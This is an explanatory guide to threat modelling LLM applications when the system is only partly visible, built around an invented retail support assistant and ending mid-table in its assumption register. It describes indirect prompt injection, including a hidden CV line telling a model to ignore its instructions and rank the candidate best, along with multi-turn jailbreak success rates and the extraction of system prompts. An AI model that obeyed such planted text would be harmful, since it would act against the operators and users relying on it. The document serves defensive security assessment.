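# Threat modelling LLM-based systems when the architecture is only partly known

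## What a threat model is, and why assessors of LLM systems see only part of the system

A threat model is a structured account of what could go wrong with a system through attack or misuse, and what its owners plan to do about it. Engineers write threat models for all kinds of software, ideally during design but often much later. More and more of the systems they review contain a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text one fragment at a time and that companies now use in chat, search and office automation. The assessor, the person or team doing the review, can rarely see all of such a system.

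Most current methods start from four questions that the security consultant Adam Shostack made standard: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good job? Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* matches each question to a task. Assessors draw the system, then look for threats to it. For each threat, someone decides whether to make the attack harder, remove the feature that allows it, pass the risk to another party, or accept it. Finally, the team checks that the drawing matches what the engineers built and that tests exist for the threats that matter. An error in the drawing affects every later step, because assessors don't list threats to a component they don't know about.

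In an invented example, a retailer buys a customer-support assistant from a software vendor. Customers type questions into a chat window on the retailer's site. The assistant reads help pages, looks up orders, stores some details from earlier conversations and can issue small refunds. The vendor runs it on its own servers, using a model that it rents from a third company. The retailer's security team has to write the threat model.

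### Diagrams, boundaries and STRIDE

Assessors usually draw a data-flow diagram, which shows a system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties that deal with it and the flows between them. In the retailer's diagram, the customer is an outside party, the chat service a process and the order database a store, with arrows showing what moves between them. The assessor draws trust boundaries across the arrows where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. These boundaries separate the customer's browser from the chat service, the retailer's order system from the vendor's servers, and the vendor from the company that supplies the model. Shostack + Associates observe that threats tend to follow data, so the assessor looks most closely at the arrows that cross a boundary.

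To work out what can go wrong, many teams check the diagram against STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised it in 1999. Each letter stands for a way to break a property that a secure system should have. The examples are invented.

| Category | Property it breaks | Example in the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A stranger chats as another customer, using an order number from a discarded parcel label |
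| Tampering | Integrity | Someone edits the help page from which the assistant takes the refund rules |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (the ability to prove who did what) | A customer denies having cancelled an order, and the vendor kept no log |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The assistant shows one customer's address to another |
| Denial of service | Availability | A script opens thousands of long chats and uses up the month's quota |
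| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A customer obtains a refund that only a supervisor may approve |

The six categories apply fairly easily to LLM systems, but they describe the results of an attack, not how an attacker achieves them. One malicious sentence in the right document could produce at least three of the six results. Published catalogues of LLM threats describe some of the methods, but to use them an assessor needs to know how text moves through the application.

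### The parts of an LLM application

Suppose a customer writes that a pair of shoes arrived in the wrong size and asks for a refund. An entry point is any place where content or commands from outside reach the system, and user input like this message comes through the most obvious one. Before calling the model, the vendor's software combines the message with the vendor's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any other material the designers want the model to use. This step, called prompt assembly, produces one long text, and the model generates a continuation of it. The model retains nothing between calls, so prompt assembly must supply any information about this customer each time.

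Some of the added material comes from retrieval, which fetches documents, here the returns policy, from a store. Some comes from memory, which is information the system saved in one session for use in later ones, such as a note that the customer prefers email. In some designs the software fetches both before the model runs. In others the model requests them, and a second round of prompt assembly adds the results. Tools are functions the model can call to look something up or change something outside itself. The model writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the prompt for another run. The system's output includes the reply in the chat window, the refund, the new note in memory and any email it sends.

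An agent is an LLM system that chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) contrasts agents with earlier chatbots, which could only produce text and kept nothing from previous conversations. A chatbot's bad answer did harm only if a person acted on it, but a compromised step in an agent can change a record or delete a file directly, and can affect later sessions through the agent's memory.

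Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats prompt assembly as a security boundary, though on a diagram it looks like a routine step that passes data along. This is justified because the step combines text from the vendor, the customer, the help pages and the order system, which warrant different levels of trust, into a single input.

### Prompt injection

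Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the user and types the text into the chat, and indirect when the text is in content the model reads. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives an example of indirect injection. An employer asks a model to summarise a job candidate's strengths and weaknesses from a CV. The candidate has added a line telling the model to ignore its instructions and call the candidate the best fit, perhaps in white text on a white page so that people don't notice it. In the retailer's system, a similar instruction could appear in a product review or an order's delivery notes.

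*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes the ordinary design as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the developer's prompt, d is the data, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. This design is weak because F receives a single string, and joining p and d does nothing to stop d from containing instructions.

Programmers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database code into a field such as a search box and the database runs it. They prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the user's text is added, so that the database can only treat that text as a value. Simon Willison drew the comparison when he named prompt injection in 2022. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the same fix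 does not work for prompt injection because natural language, unlike SQL, has no grammar that lets a parser separate code from data, and because developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Developers mark the parts of a prompt with delimiters and role labels such as "user" or "tool". These marks help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says they are not a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a mechanism that would explain why. They built probes that infer from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to text. The role depended more on the text's style than on its label, so the model assigned the user role to a command on a web page if the command sounded like a user. The degree of confusion, measured before the model wrote anything,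 predicted whether an attack would succeed.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone with fewer powers can talk into using its powers on their behalf. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never be fully eliminated. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible for one broad class of models, those in which instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces a separation between them. It argues that the shared representation makes it impossible to recover reliably where a piece of text came from, that untrusted text enters the same computation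 that controls behaviour, and that finite training cannot cover the unlimited ways to phrase an instruction.

The proof rules out a perfect defence, but it does not set the rate at which attacks succeed, and that rate has dropped a good deal. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 97% on several tests of resistance to indirect injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers targeting Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts in a general test, and never succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. But the zero depended on two extra safeguards in Anthropic's own products, one that scans incoming data and one that blocks dangerous actions. Without them the rate was 3.7%. A retailer that knows only the name of the model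 behind its assistant cannot tell which figure is closer to its own case.

### What the assessor can see, and what the attacker can

Security testers classify their access by how much of a system they can inspect. With white-box access, an assessor can read the code, prompts and configuration and, for a model, the weights, which are the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. With black-box access, the assessor can only send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access falls between the two and might include some documents, an administrator's console and perhaps a few logs. An assessor can have all three kinds of access within one system. The retailer's team has white-box access to its own order database, grey-box access to the vendor's application and black-box access to the rented model. The model is therefore a closed component, meaning that the team must reason about it without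 being able to inspect it.

People also use these words to describe what attackers can see, and confusing the two uses leads to serious mistakes. Assessors know what they can see themselves, but they have to assume what an attacker can see. That assumption belongs in the assumption register, the maintained list of statements that the analysis takes as true but that could prove false. A team that cannot read the vendor's system prompt can easily assume that attackers cannot read it either. Yet a former employee of the vendor may have memorised it, another customer may see most of it on a settings page, and a persistent outsider may get the model to repeat it. If the model's weights are public, attackers can also study them for as long as they like on their own machines.

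An assessor can also have more access than its tests use. OpenAI has complete access to its own models, but GPT-Red, the automated attacker that Help Net Security describes, works as an outsider would, by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again.

### Missing documents and closed services

Incomplete knowledge of the system is a long-standing problem in threat modelling. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) reports 10 interviews with 13 security staff at seven large organisations in energy, finance, shipping, transport and government, held between August 2022 and February 2023. The interviewees said that usable architectural documents seldom existed. One said that "the documentation we get is almost never up-to-date", and another said that there was no single true record even at the conceptual level. Sessions therefore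 began with people reconstructing the system. Organisations that had bought their software depended on suppliers for security documents, which varied widely in detail. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023) covers the same interviews at greater length for the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, which sponsored the work, so the two publications are one study.

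The study is small and for that reason gives no percentages. The interviews also ended before most companies had an LLM product to assess. Still, the participants do threat modelling at organisations with thousands of employees and dedicated security teams, and smaller firms probably don't keep better records.

LLM products add suppliers who publish little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 items of public information on each of 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Eight of the items concerned safety, and the researchers found no information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries. Agents for business workflows, the group nearest to the retailer's assistant, had the highest share of empty safety entries, at 66%. Of the 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety testing, and 23 were fully closed. Staufer and colleagues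 write that customers who build agents on business platforms cannot inspect the underlying model, and that platform operators cannot foresee every use customers will make of the platform.

The index shows what an assessor can learn before asking anyone, so an empty entry means that the researchers found no public information. The developer may have run the tests and kept the results private, and a buyer with a contract and a confidentiality agreement can often get more than a researcher can find online. The index also leaves out products made for a single domain, and the retailer's assistant may be one of them.

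Developers of the underlying models also leave gaps in what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build products, against 100 yes-or-no indicators. The mean score was 40.69, against 58 the year before, though the fall may partly reflect changes to the indicators, only nine of which stayed the same. The individual results are more useful to an assessor. Six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Six, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no protocol for versions and retirements, without which a customer may struggle to know which version is answering. Only three published evidence of how well their safeguards work. Nearly all the agents in the index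 by Staufer and colleagues run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so an assessor often lacks information from both the vendor and the model developer.

### Behaviour that varies

Full documentation would still leave a gap in what assessors know, because an LLM can produce different outputs from the same input. Conventional testing assumes that an attack that fails today will fail tomorrow if nobody changes the code. Suppose a message has an independent 2% chance of tricking the retailer's assistant each time it is sent. A tester who sends it 50 times has a 0.98^50, or about 36%, chance of seeing no successes, in which case they may well record that the attack does not work. Microsoft points out that even behaviour that appears once in a million interactions may appear thousands of times a day in a worldwide service.

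Settings that the customer never sees can substantially change how often attacks succeed. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 closed models, in which researchers tried to overcome each model's refusals over several messages. Against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, which is the default, 88% of these attacks succeeded. Turning reasoning on roughly halved the rate. The researchers found no public benchmark or model card that reported this kind of difference. If the retailer's vendor had built on that model, the security team could face either rate, and the vendor could switch between them by changing one line of configuration.

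## Collecting evidence and drawing a first diagram with the unknowns marked

In this invented example, the retailer's security team starts with four facts about its support assistant. Customers reach it through a chat window on the website. According to the vendor's brochure, the assistant answers from the help centre and order records. The administrator's console has a switch for email replies. The contract names the company that provides the model but gives no version.

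The team can also list five things it doesn't know:

- whether the assistant remembers anything between sessions
- what its tools have permission to do
- who can write to the help-centre index, the searchable copy of the help pages
- whether the chat window loads images from other sites
- whether the model can change without notice

Before looking for threats, the team has to find out what it can with reasonable effort, then draw the system so that nobody later mistakes a guess for a fact. Microsoft advises assessors to model a system as it actually operates, not as simplified design documents present it. For an LLM system, that means learning how software assembles prompts and memory, which outside data comes in, which tools the model can call, whether it acts only when asked, where a person must approve an action, and what enforces that approval. The team will need more than one source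 of evidence to cover all of this.

### Documents, code and people

The best starting point is the builders' own documentation, though it establishes only what they intended when they wrote it. AWS's *Threat modeling your generative AI workload to evaluate security risk* recommends that builders supply data-flow diagrams that follow a request through each hop, their assumptions about users and connected systems, and their main design decisions with the reasons. The reasons are especially valuable because an assessor can rarely recover them from code.

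Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025), in *ThreMoLIA*, a proposal for drafting threat models with an LLM, would add requirements, earlier threat models and monitoring data from the running system. They warn that this material varies in quality and that companies use their own terms and diagram styles. For example, two documents may both mention the assistant's "memory", one referring to the conversation so far and the other to a permanent store.

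Code and configuration are stronger evidence, provided they match what is running. Code shows what the system can do, while configuration often decides what it does today. The retailer can see only the configuration in the console. The email switch there shows the vendor built an email feature, so email belongs on the diagram even if the switch is off. The switch doesn't show which addresses the assistant can email, or whether the vendor's staff can also turn the feature on.

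Interviews reveal undocumented details, such as a shared password or a workaround that became permanent. People know their own part of a system best, and they describe it as they last saw it. Questions about particular events ("who last changed a help page, and how?") tend to get better answers than questions about policy. If two employees both learned about the assistant from the vendor's brochure, their accounts count as one source.

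A contract records what a supplier has promised, which may differ from what the system does. The retailer's contract doesn't settle whether the model can change without notice. The answer may be in the vendor's agreement with the model provider, which the retailer hasn't seen. It is worth asking the vendor for dated, written answers with the name of the person who gave them, because a salesperson and an engineer may answer the same question differently.

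### Bills of materials

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines a software bill of materials (SBOM) as a nested inventory of the elements that make up an application. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners set out what the inventory should contain in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaces an American list from 2021. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed on additional elements for AI systems. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, expects that list to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

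An assessor can use an SBOM to check components against lists of known vulnerabilities and to find evidence that conflicts with a brochure. For example, if the retailer's vendor supplied an SBOM that listed a database for saved conversations, the team would have good reason to suspect that the system keeps memory between sessions.

A bill of materials can meet the formal requirements and still contain little information. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated bills of materials for 97,940 public models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Every file had all the required fields, but on average only 19.5% of the model-card fields, such as those for limitations and safety risks, had any content. Only 211 files had a substantive description of the model. The generator worked from public pages, so a vendor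 describing its own product could do much better. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) also cites research showing that existing SBOM formats could not express a model's architecture or the origin of its training data.

The list may also differ from what runs. According to *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026), establishing what actually executes, rather than what was declared, requires data captured at run time. Containers, the packages in which companies ship software, can inherit components that the application's own lists omit. Even a complete and accurate list of parts would not show the retailer who can write to the help-centre index.

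### Machine-readable tool lists

Many LLM applications connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling them. When queried, an MCP server lists each tool's name, input format and description. An assessor who can query the server can therefore get much the same information about the tools as the model receives.

The tool lists are well formed but often omit information that matters for security. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random from the official registry. Only 195 started and completed the opening exchange. All 2,766 of their tools had valid input formats, but 58.8% had no annotations, the optional labels that indicate whether a tool only reads data, can destroy data, is safe to repeat or reaches outside systems.

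Model Context Protocol (2026) calls these labels hints and warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so applications must not rely on labels from servers they don't trust. When labels are missing, the standard's defaults are that the tool changes things, may destroy data, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. Assessors can use the same worst-case defaults. The retailer's team should treat the order tool as able to change orders until it learns otherwise.

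Descriptions can be wrong too. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. Its LLM-based checker found a mismatch in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one. In a test on 400 real tools, the checker caught 192 of 197 mismatches and raised few false alarms. One trading tool was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order, but its code placed the order directly. Another tool was described as converting a PDF locally, but it uploaded the file to an outside service. Shi and colleagues point out that many mismatches occur without an attacker, because developers change the code and forget to update the description.

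A tool list is therefore good evidence of which calls the model can issue, but weaker evidence of what happens after a call. It also doesn't show which account a tool uses. A tool named "look up order" may log in with an account that can cancel orders.

### Logs and authorised observation

Good logs record the prompts and context, which input led to which action, and which tools ran. They establish that something happened, but are much weaker evidence that something cannot happen, because the feature may have been idle or the logging incomplete. If the retailer's database logs showed the vendor's account only reading orders for a month, the account might still have permission to change them. The team has asked the database administrator, who can look up that permission directly, but has no answer yet.

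The team can also use the assistant and observe what it does. The team first needs the vendor's written permission, covering which accounts it may use, when it may test and which actions are off limits, because the assistant runs on someone else's servers and may change live records. Testing with an invented customer and order avoids involving real people. A browser's developer tools list every address the chat window contacts, so one session could show the window fetching a picture from another site. A session without such a fetch would be much weaker evidence that the window can't make one, since the assistant may not have produced a picture that day.

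### Identifying the model from its answers

Observation can also help identify an unknown model version. Each model's answers to trivial requests follow a stable pattern, which researchers use as a fingerprint. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) counted how often each of 94 models gave each answer to requests such as "Name a sound". Given a new set of answers, the method picks the model most likely to have produced them. With 40 one-word answers, it chose the exact model 92.5% of the time, against 1.1% by chance.

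Those figures come from querying models directly, with no added instructions. A one-line system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, and a shop's assistant might refuse to name a sound. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) tested conditions closer to the retailer's. They hid 12 models behind 18 system prompts, wrote questions to suit each service, and compared the answers with those of 27 candidate models. They identified the right model 80.6% of the time, compared with 7.5% to 48.1% for three earlier methods. A filter for off-topic questions rejected 133 of the 144 questions from one older method and 3 of the 54 from theirs.

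Checking a model's claimed identity is a different task from naming an unknown model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) tested identity checking on 165 models and found false acceptance and false rejection rates of 7.3% at the threshold where the two are equal. Predicting a model's family from its nearest neighbour among the others was correct in 59.5% of cases. That is well above chance (18.4%), but too weak as evidence for the retailer to accuse its vendor of using a different provider.

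Configuration can also cause these methods to misidentify a model. Parikh found that Kimi K2.5 with its reasoning mode off gives the same answers as the older Kimi K2. The method can also identify only models it has already profiled, so it would label a vendor's private variant as the most similar model among those.

Even so, fingerprints sometimes expose a false statement. Of 96 commercial endpoints that Parikh audited, 92 matched the model they were claimed to serve. One sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers like those of Google's Gemma 4, and two of its three replies about its identity named Gemma 4. Its token counts (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers bill) also matched Gemma 4's exactly. The provider replied that it served Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. An assessor in that position should record the provider's reply alongside the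 measurements, not in place of them.

Billed token counts can also reveal hidden text. A one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 but only 12 on GPT-4o, so someone had added a long passage before the question. However, a bill without extra tokens does not rule out hidden text. Five models knew the current date although the text that might have supplied it was not billed.

For the retailer, the most practical use is probably noticing change. When Parikh retested fourteen models weeks or months later, they gave the same favourite answer to 89% of the questions. The team could ask a set of shopping questions now, save the answers, and repeat the questions each month. A clear shift would be a reason to ask the vendor what changed, though a new system prompt could cause one as easily as a new model.

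Outsiders can use the same techniques. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) disguised multiple-choice questions as CAPTCHAs. With ten answers, they identified the model from among 25 candidates 99.0% of the time. The team should therefore not rely on the model's name staying secret from attackers.

### A model's account of itself

Asking the assistant what model it is, which tools it has and what its instructions are can't replace this work, because its answers may be wrong. Yan and colleagues asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each. The models gave their exact name in 8% of the answers and a wrong one in 35.6%. Repeating the question doesn't help much, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as Claude Sonnet 5 did when it called itself GPT-5 in all ten answers.

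A model generates its answers from its training and its current prompt, and it has no separate way to inspect the system around it. If the vendor has put a name in the prompt, the model will probably repeat that name, whether or not it is true. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports identity cues in the first two lines of the system prompts of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. When first asked for its instructions, Gemini only repeated the request, and the experimenters had to draw out an approximation of the text one line at a time.

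Questions about tools have the same problem. The assistant may list some of its tools correctly and invent the rest, and it has no access to permissions that other software enforces. Its answers are still useful as leads, so if it mentions refunds, the team should ask the vendor about them. The assistant's denial that it has a memory is almost no evidence, but if it repeats a made-up detail that a tester gave it in an earlier session, the team has observed memory.

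### Four marks for the diagram

The team now needs a way to carry these differences in evidence onto the drawing. Four marks are enough.

- **Observed**: someone on the team saw it in this system, or read it in the live configuration or logs. The note beside the mark gives the date.
- **Stated**: a named person or document asserts it, and the team hasn't checked.
- **Assumed**: nobody with direct knowledge has confirmed it, but the team takes it as true so that work can continue.
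- **Unknown**: the team has neither evidence nor a working position.

An element and its properties often need separate marks. For example, the retailer's team has observed the email switch but doesn't know the permitted recipients, and a single mark on the email box would hide that gap. When the team needs an answer for the analysis that nobody has, it makes a working assumption, changes the mark from unknown to assumed, and enters the assumption in the register.

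The table lists what the team draws in the retailer's first diagram, in addition to the trust boundaries described earlier.

| Element | Evidence | Mark | Properties still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window in the browser | The team has used it | Observed | None listed yet |
| Loading of outside images (placeholder) | None | Unknown | Whether it happens, and from which sites |
| Prompt assembly on the vendor's servers | Every LLM application needs this step | Assumed | What it joins, and in what order |
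| Help-centre index | Brochure | Stated | Who can write to it |
| Order tool and order records | Brochure | Stated | Whether the tool can change orders or issue refunds |
| Email replies | Switch in the console | Observed | Permitted recipients and contents |
| Memory between sessions (placeholder) | None | Unknown | Whether it exists, what it saves, for how long |
| Rented model | Contract names the provider | Stated | Version, and whether it can change without notice |

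Two rows are placeholders for parts that may not exist. The team draws memory as a dashed box on the vendor's side, marked with a question mark. One dashed arrow runs into it from the chat service, and another runs from it to prompt assembly. Without the box, nobody would ask what happens when text from one conversation turns up in a later one. If the vendor later shows that no such store exists, the team can quickly delete the box and note why. The team draws outside images as a dashed arrow from the chat window to an unnamed website, because fetching an image sends a request to its host.

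A placeholder should describe a function and leave the design open. "Memory between sessions?" is enough, because guessing at a particular database would add detail that someone might later take for fact. A feature deserves a placeholder if it is common in products of this kind and would add an entry point, a data store or an outgoing channel. If the diagram fills up with unlikely features, readers stop paying attention to the dashed boxes.

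### When to stop collecting

The team can start listing threats once it has marked every element, sent a question about each unknown to a named person, and found that recent enquiries changed marks but added no boxes or arrows. It also helps to set a time limit in advance, perhaps two weeks for a product of this size, because a vendor may take months to reply or never reply.

Another reason not to wait for a complete picture is that the team can't tell which gaps are worth investigating until it has looked for threats. The exact sequence of prompt assembly may matter little, while the order tool's permissions could determine whether a successful attack reveals a delivery date or pays out money. AWS recommends agreeing on which events reopen a threat model, such as a new feature that changes the data flows. The team can include a late answer from the vendor among them.

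## What an assumption register records

Much of the retailer's threat model will depend on what the security team writes in the assumption register, because the team has observed only two of the eight elements in its first diagram. *Threat modeling in practice*, a guide from the software-security foundation OWASP, includes a list of assumptions among the usual contents of a threat model, so that people can check or challenge them as threats change.

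### How an assumption differs from a requirement or a fact

Engineers use the word "assumption" loosely. Corallo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *What do you assume?*, define a security-related assumption as a statement that someone takes as true, that can be violated, and that comes from a particular perspective. They wanted to work from real examples but found that companies rarely publish their security assumptions, so they interviewed nine security researchers at a German university, using the Dutch smart grid as a common scenario, and reviewed 53 publications. That is a narrow base, and they present the definition as a theory that still needs testing with software engineers.

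The perspective behind an assumption is easy to overlook. In "Only staff can edit help pages", the retailer may take "staff" to mean its employees, who write the pages, while the vendor may take it to mean its engineers, who run the index.

The account that the order tool uses to reach the retailer's database shows how an assumption differs from its neighbours. The team could write any of these sentences about it:

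- **Open question:** Can the account change orders?
- **Assumption:** The account can't change orders.
- **Requirement:** The vendor must use an account that can't change orders.
- **Fact:** The database administrator read the account's permissions on 3 March, and they don't allow changes.

The team can't base its reasoning on the question, because the team hasn't taken a position on the answer. The requirement obliges the vendor to do something but doesn't show that the vendor has done it. According to Corallo and colleagues, an assumption becomes a requirement when a design decision is supposed to make it true. The retailer can do better than assume the account is restricted, because it owns the database and can restrict the account itself. It doesn't have that control over the rented model.

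Facts can also go out of date. If the administrator checked a permission in March, the team can only assume that it is the same in June, because someone may have changed it. The register therefore needs an entry for any fact that a threat depends on and that could change. It also needs one for any claim marked "stated" on the diagram, once the team relies on it.

Decisions about scope need a separate list from assumptions. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft for people who write web standards, defines an assumption as a condition believed to be true for the threat model to hold, and treats "out of scope" as a different kind of record. "We did not examine denial of service" describes the team's work, so no discovery about the assistant can refute it. An excluded threat is one the team leaves out because an assumption seems to rule it out, so the team may have to reconsider it after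 a discovery about the assistant.

### What people use assumptions for

Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) collected 640 assumptions from 96 threat models for *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*. Master's students wrote 91 of the models and experienced practitioners wrote five. All the models cover the same system, an online service that produces PDF documents such as invoices and payslips and delivers them by email, online banking or post.

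The participants worked on paper for 2.5 hours from a finished data-flow diagram and listed their assumptions on a separate sheet. To fit the time, they looked only at document delivery and at four of the six STRIDE categories, leaving out denial of service and elevation of privilege. Two experts then classified the assumptions separately and discussed the cases where they disagreed. On average, each model contained just under seven assumptions.

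| Role of the assumption | Students' assumptions (602) | Experts' assumptions (38) |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes threats | 351 (58%) | 28 (74%) |
| Explains why a threat is present | 144 (24%) | 7 (18%) |
| Explains a threat's priority | 95 (16%) | 1 (3%) |
| Unclear | 12 (2%) | 2 (5%) |

Most of the assumptions, then, excluded threats. One participant wrote that encryption keys are stored safely, which removed every threat that starts with a stolen key. The main reason to keep a register is to record these exclusions. Colleagues can dispute, rank and test a threat that appears on the list, but the assumption may be the only trace of one that was left out.

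Only 180 of the students' assumptions and 16 of the experts', about 31% of the total, were written with their effect on threats. For the others, Van Landuyt and Joosen had to work out the effect from the rest of the threat model, and in 14 cases they couldn't. One of the 14 was that two parts of the system communicate through sockets, an ordinary way for programs to exchange data. This may well have been true, but they couldn't tell why the participant had written it down.

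About 65% of the assumptions named an element of the diagram, usually just one. Many supplied details that a data-flow diagram has no standard way to show: 40% described a security measure such as encrypted passwords, 16% added detail about data flows, and 13% explained what the trust boundary meant. Only about 9% referred to attackers, even by implication, and only about 12% to trust in outside parties. Van Landuyt and Joosen consider these omissions a problem because attackers and trust both change over time. An attack that is infeasible today may become feasible once data has leaked or someone has found a flaw.

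The raters also looked for assumptions that were clearly implausible for this system. They found 39 among the students' 602 (6.5%) and one among the experts' 38. One student assumed that delivery status reports contain nothing useful to an attacker, although the reports reveal whether a recipient has received or read a document. The rate per assumption is low, but 23 of the 91 students, about a quarter, made at least one. Plausibility is also a weak test, because a plausible assumption about a closed component can still be false.

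The figures come from a short exercise, done mostly by students, on one system that contained no LLM. The time limit may have encouraged participants to exclude threats, though Van Landuyt and Joosen reply that teams in industry are short of time too. Five experts are too few to show that experts exclude more threats than students do. The study also did not test whether better-documented assumptions lead to better threat models, so its advice on documentation rests on argument.

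Unlike the retailer's team, the participants knew the system from their coursework and had a diagram showing every part they had to analyse. They therefore had little reason to assume that a part did or didn't exist. The retailer's team must make such assumptions about memory and outside images, so a larger share of its assumptions will probably concern the system's basic structure.

### The fields of an entry

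Shostack's book on threat modelling has a template for recording assumptions. Van Landuyt and Joosen describe it as having columns for the impact if the assumption is wrong, the person to talk to and the person following up, with the assumption itself written as free text. Shostack also advises teams to keep validating assumptions during later development and to track the checks in the same system as their other work.

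The template makes sure someone deals with the assumption. The study's results suggest dividing the free text into separate fields, because most participants left out the effect when nothing prompted them for it. An assessor with partial access must also record where the claim came from. Meeting these needs takes ten fields.

| Field | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A short label, such as A1, that threats and tests can cite |
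| Condition | One claim that could prove false |
| Effect | The threats that the condition excludes, brings in or re-ranks, each by name |
| Diagram element | The box, arrow or boundary that the condition describes |
| Evidence | What supports the condition, who supplied it and when |
| Confidence | How well that evidence supports the condition |
| Consequence if wrong | What could happen to customers or the company |
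| Owner | The person who must get an answer |
| Check | What would confirm or refute the condition, and who can help |
| Review date | When the team will look again, even if nothing seems to have changed |

The effect field lists the threats the team needs to reopen if the condition fails, while the consequence field records, for managers, how much a failure could matter. Corallo and colleagues found that consequences can be legal or physical as well as technical. If the assistant disclosed customers' addresses, for example, the retailer might have to notify a regulator.

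The owner of an assumption and the person who can help check it are often different people. The vendor's engineer may be the only one who knows how memory works, but has no duty to finish the retailer's threat model. The owner should be someone at the retailer who will notice when the engineer hasn't replied.

A spreadsheet is enough for a small register. Larger organisations may soon be able to exchange assumptions between tools. Version 2.0 of CycloneDX, a standard format for bills of materials, will add machine-readable descriptions of a system's trust boundaries, data flows and design assumptions.

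### Why the effect belongs in the entry

Van Landuyt and Joosen analysed each assumption as a condition followed by its role in the threat model. Entries written the same way, as "condition, therefore effect", have several advantages over bare statements such as "passwords are encrypted".

Recording which threats an assumption rules out, and why, is most useful in practice when the assumption turns out to be false. The team then has to reconsider those threats, and it can't do that without knowing which they are. Van Landuyt and Joosen argue that an analyst should be able to query a threat model afterwards and find out why it omits a particular threat. If the register states only the assumption, someone has to reconstruct the reasoning, perhaps after its author has left.

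The form also lets a reader accept the condition and reject the conclusion. One of the study's examples of a complete assumption was that, because certain data flows are encrypted, one process is immune to tampering through malicious parameters. That conclusion looks doubtful, because encryption stops an outsider from altering data in transit but doesn't stop a sender with permission to connect from encrypting malicious parameters. If the participant had written only "the data flows are encrypted", reviewers could not have seen the same mistake.

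An effect without a condition is no better. One participant wrote that repudiation by the print service "poses no threat". The participant gave no reason, so nobody can check the claim or notice when it stops being true.

Requiring each entry to name an effect helps the team keep the register short. If nobody can name a threat that would change, as with the sockets, the statement may belong in the system description and needs no owner or review date.

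Van Landuyt and Joosen would store only some assumptions separately. If a condition explains why a threat exists or has a certain priority, they recommend recording it with the threat as a precondition. That works well for a single threat. When several threats depend on the same condition, it is safer to write it once in the register and cite its identifier beside each threat, because separate copies can become inconsistent.

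### Five entries for the support assistant

The retailer's team begins with five entries. All the names, dates and findings in them are invented. The first table gives each condition and its effect.

| | Condition | Therefore the team ... | Diagram element |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | No memory is shared between customers' sessions | leaves out leaks from one customer to another through memory, and instructions that one customer plants for another | Memory placeholder and its two arrows |
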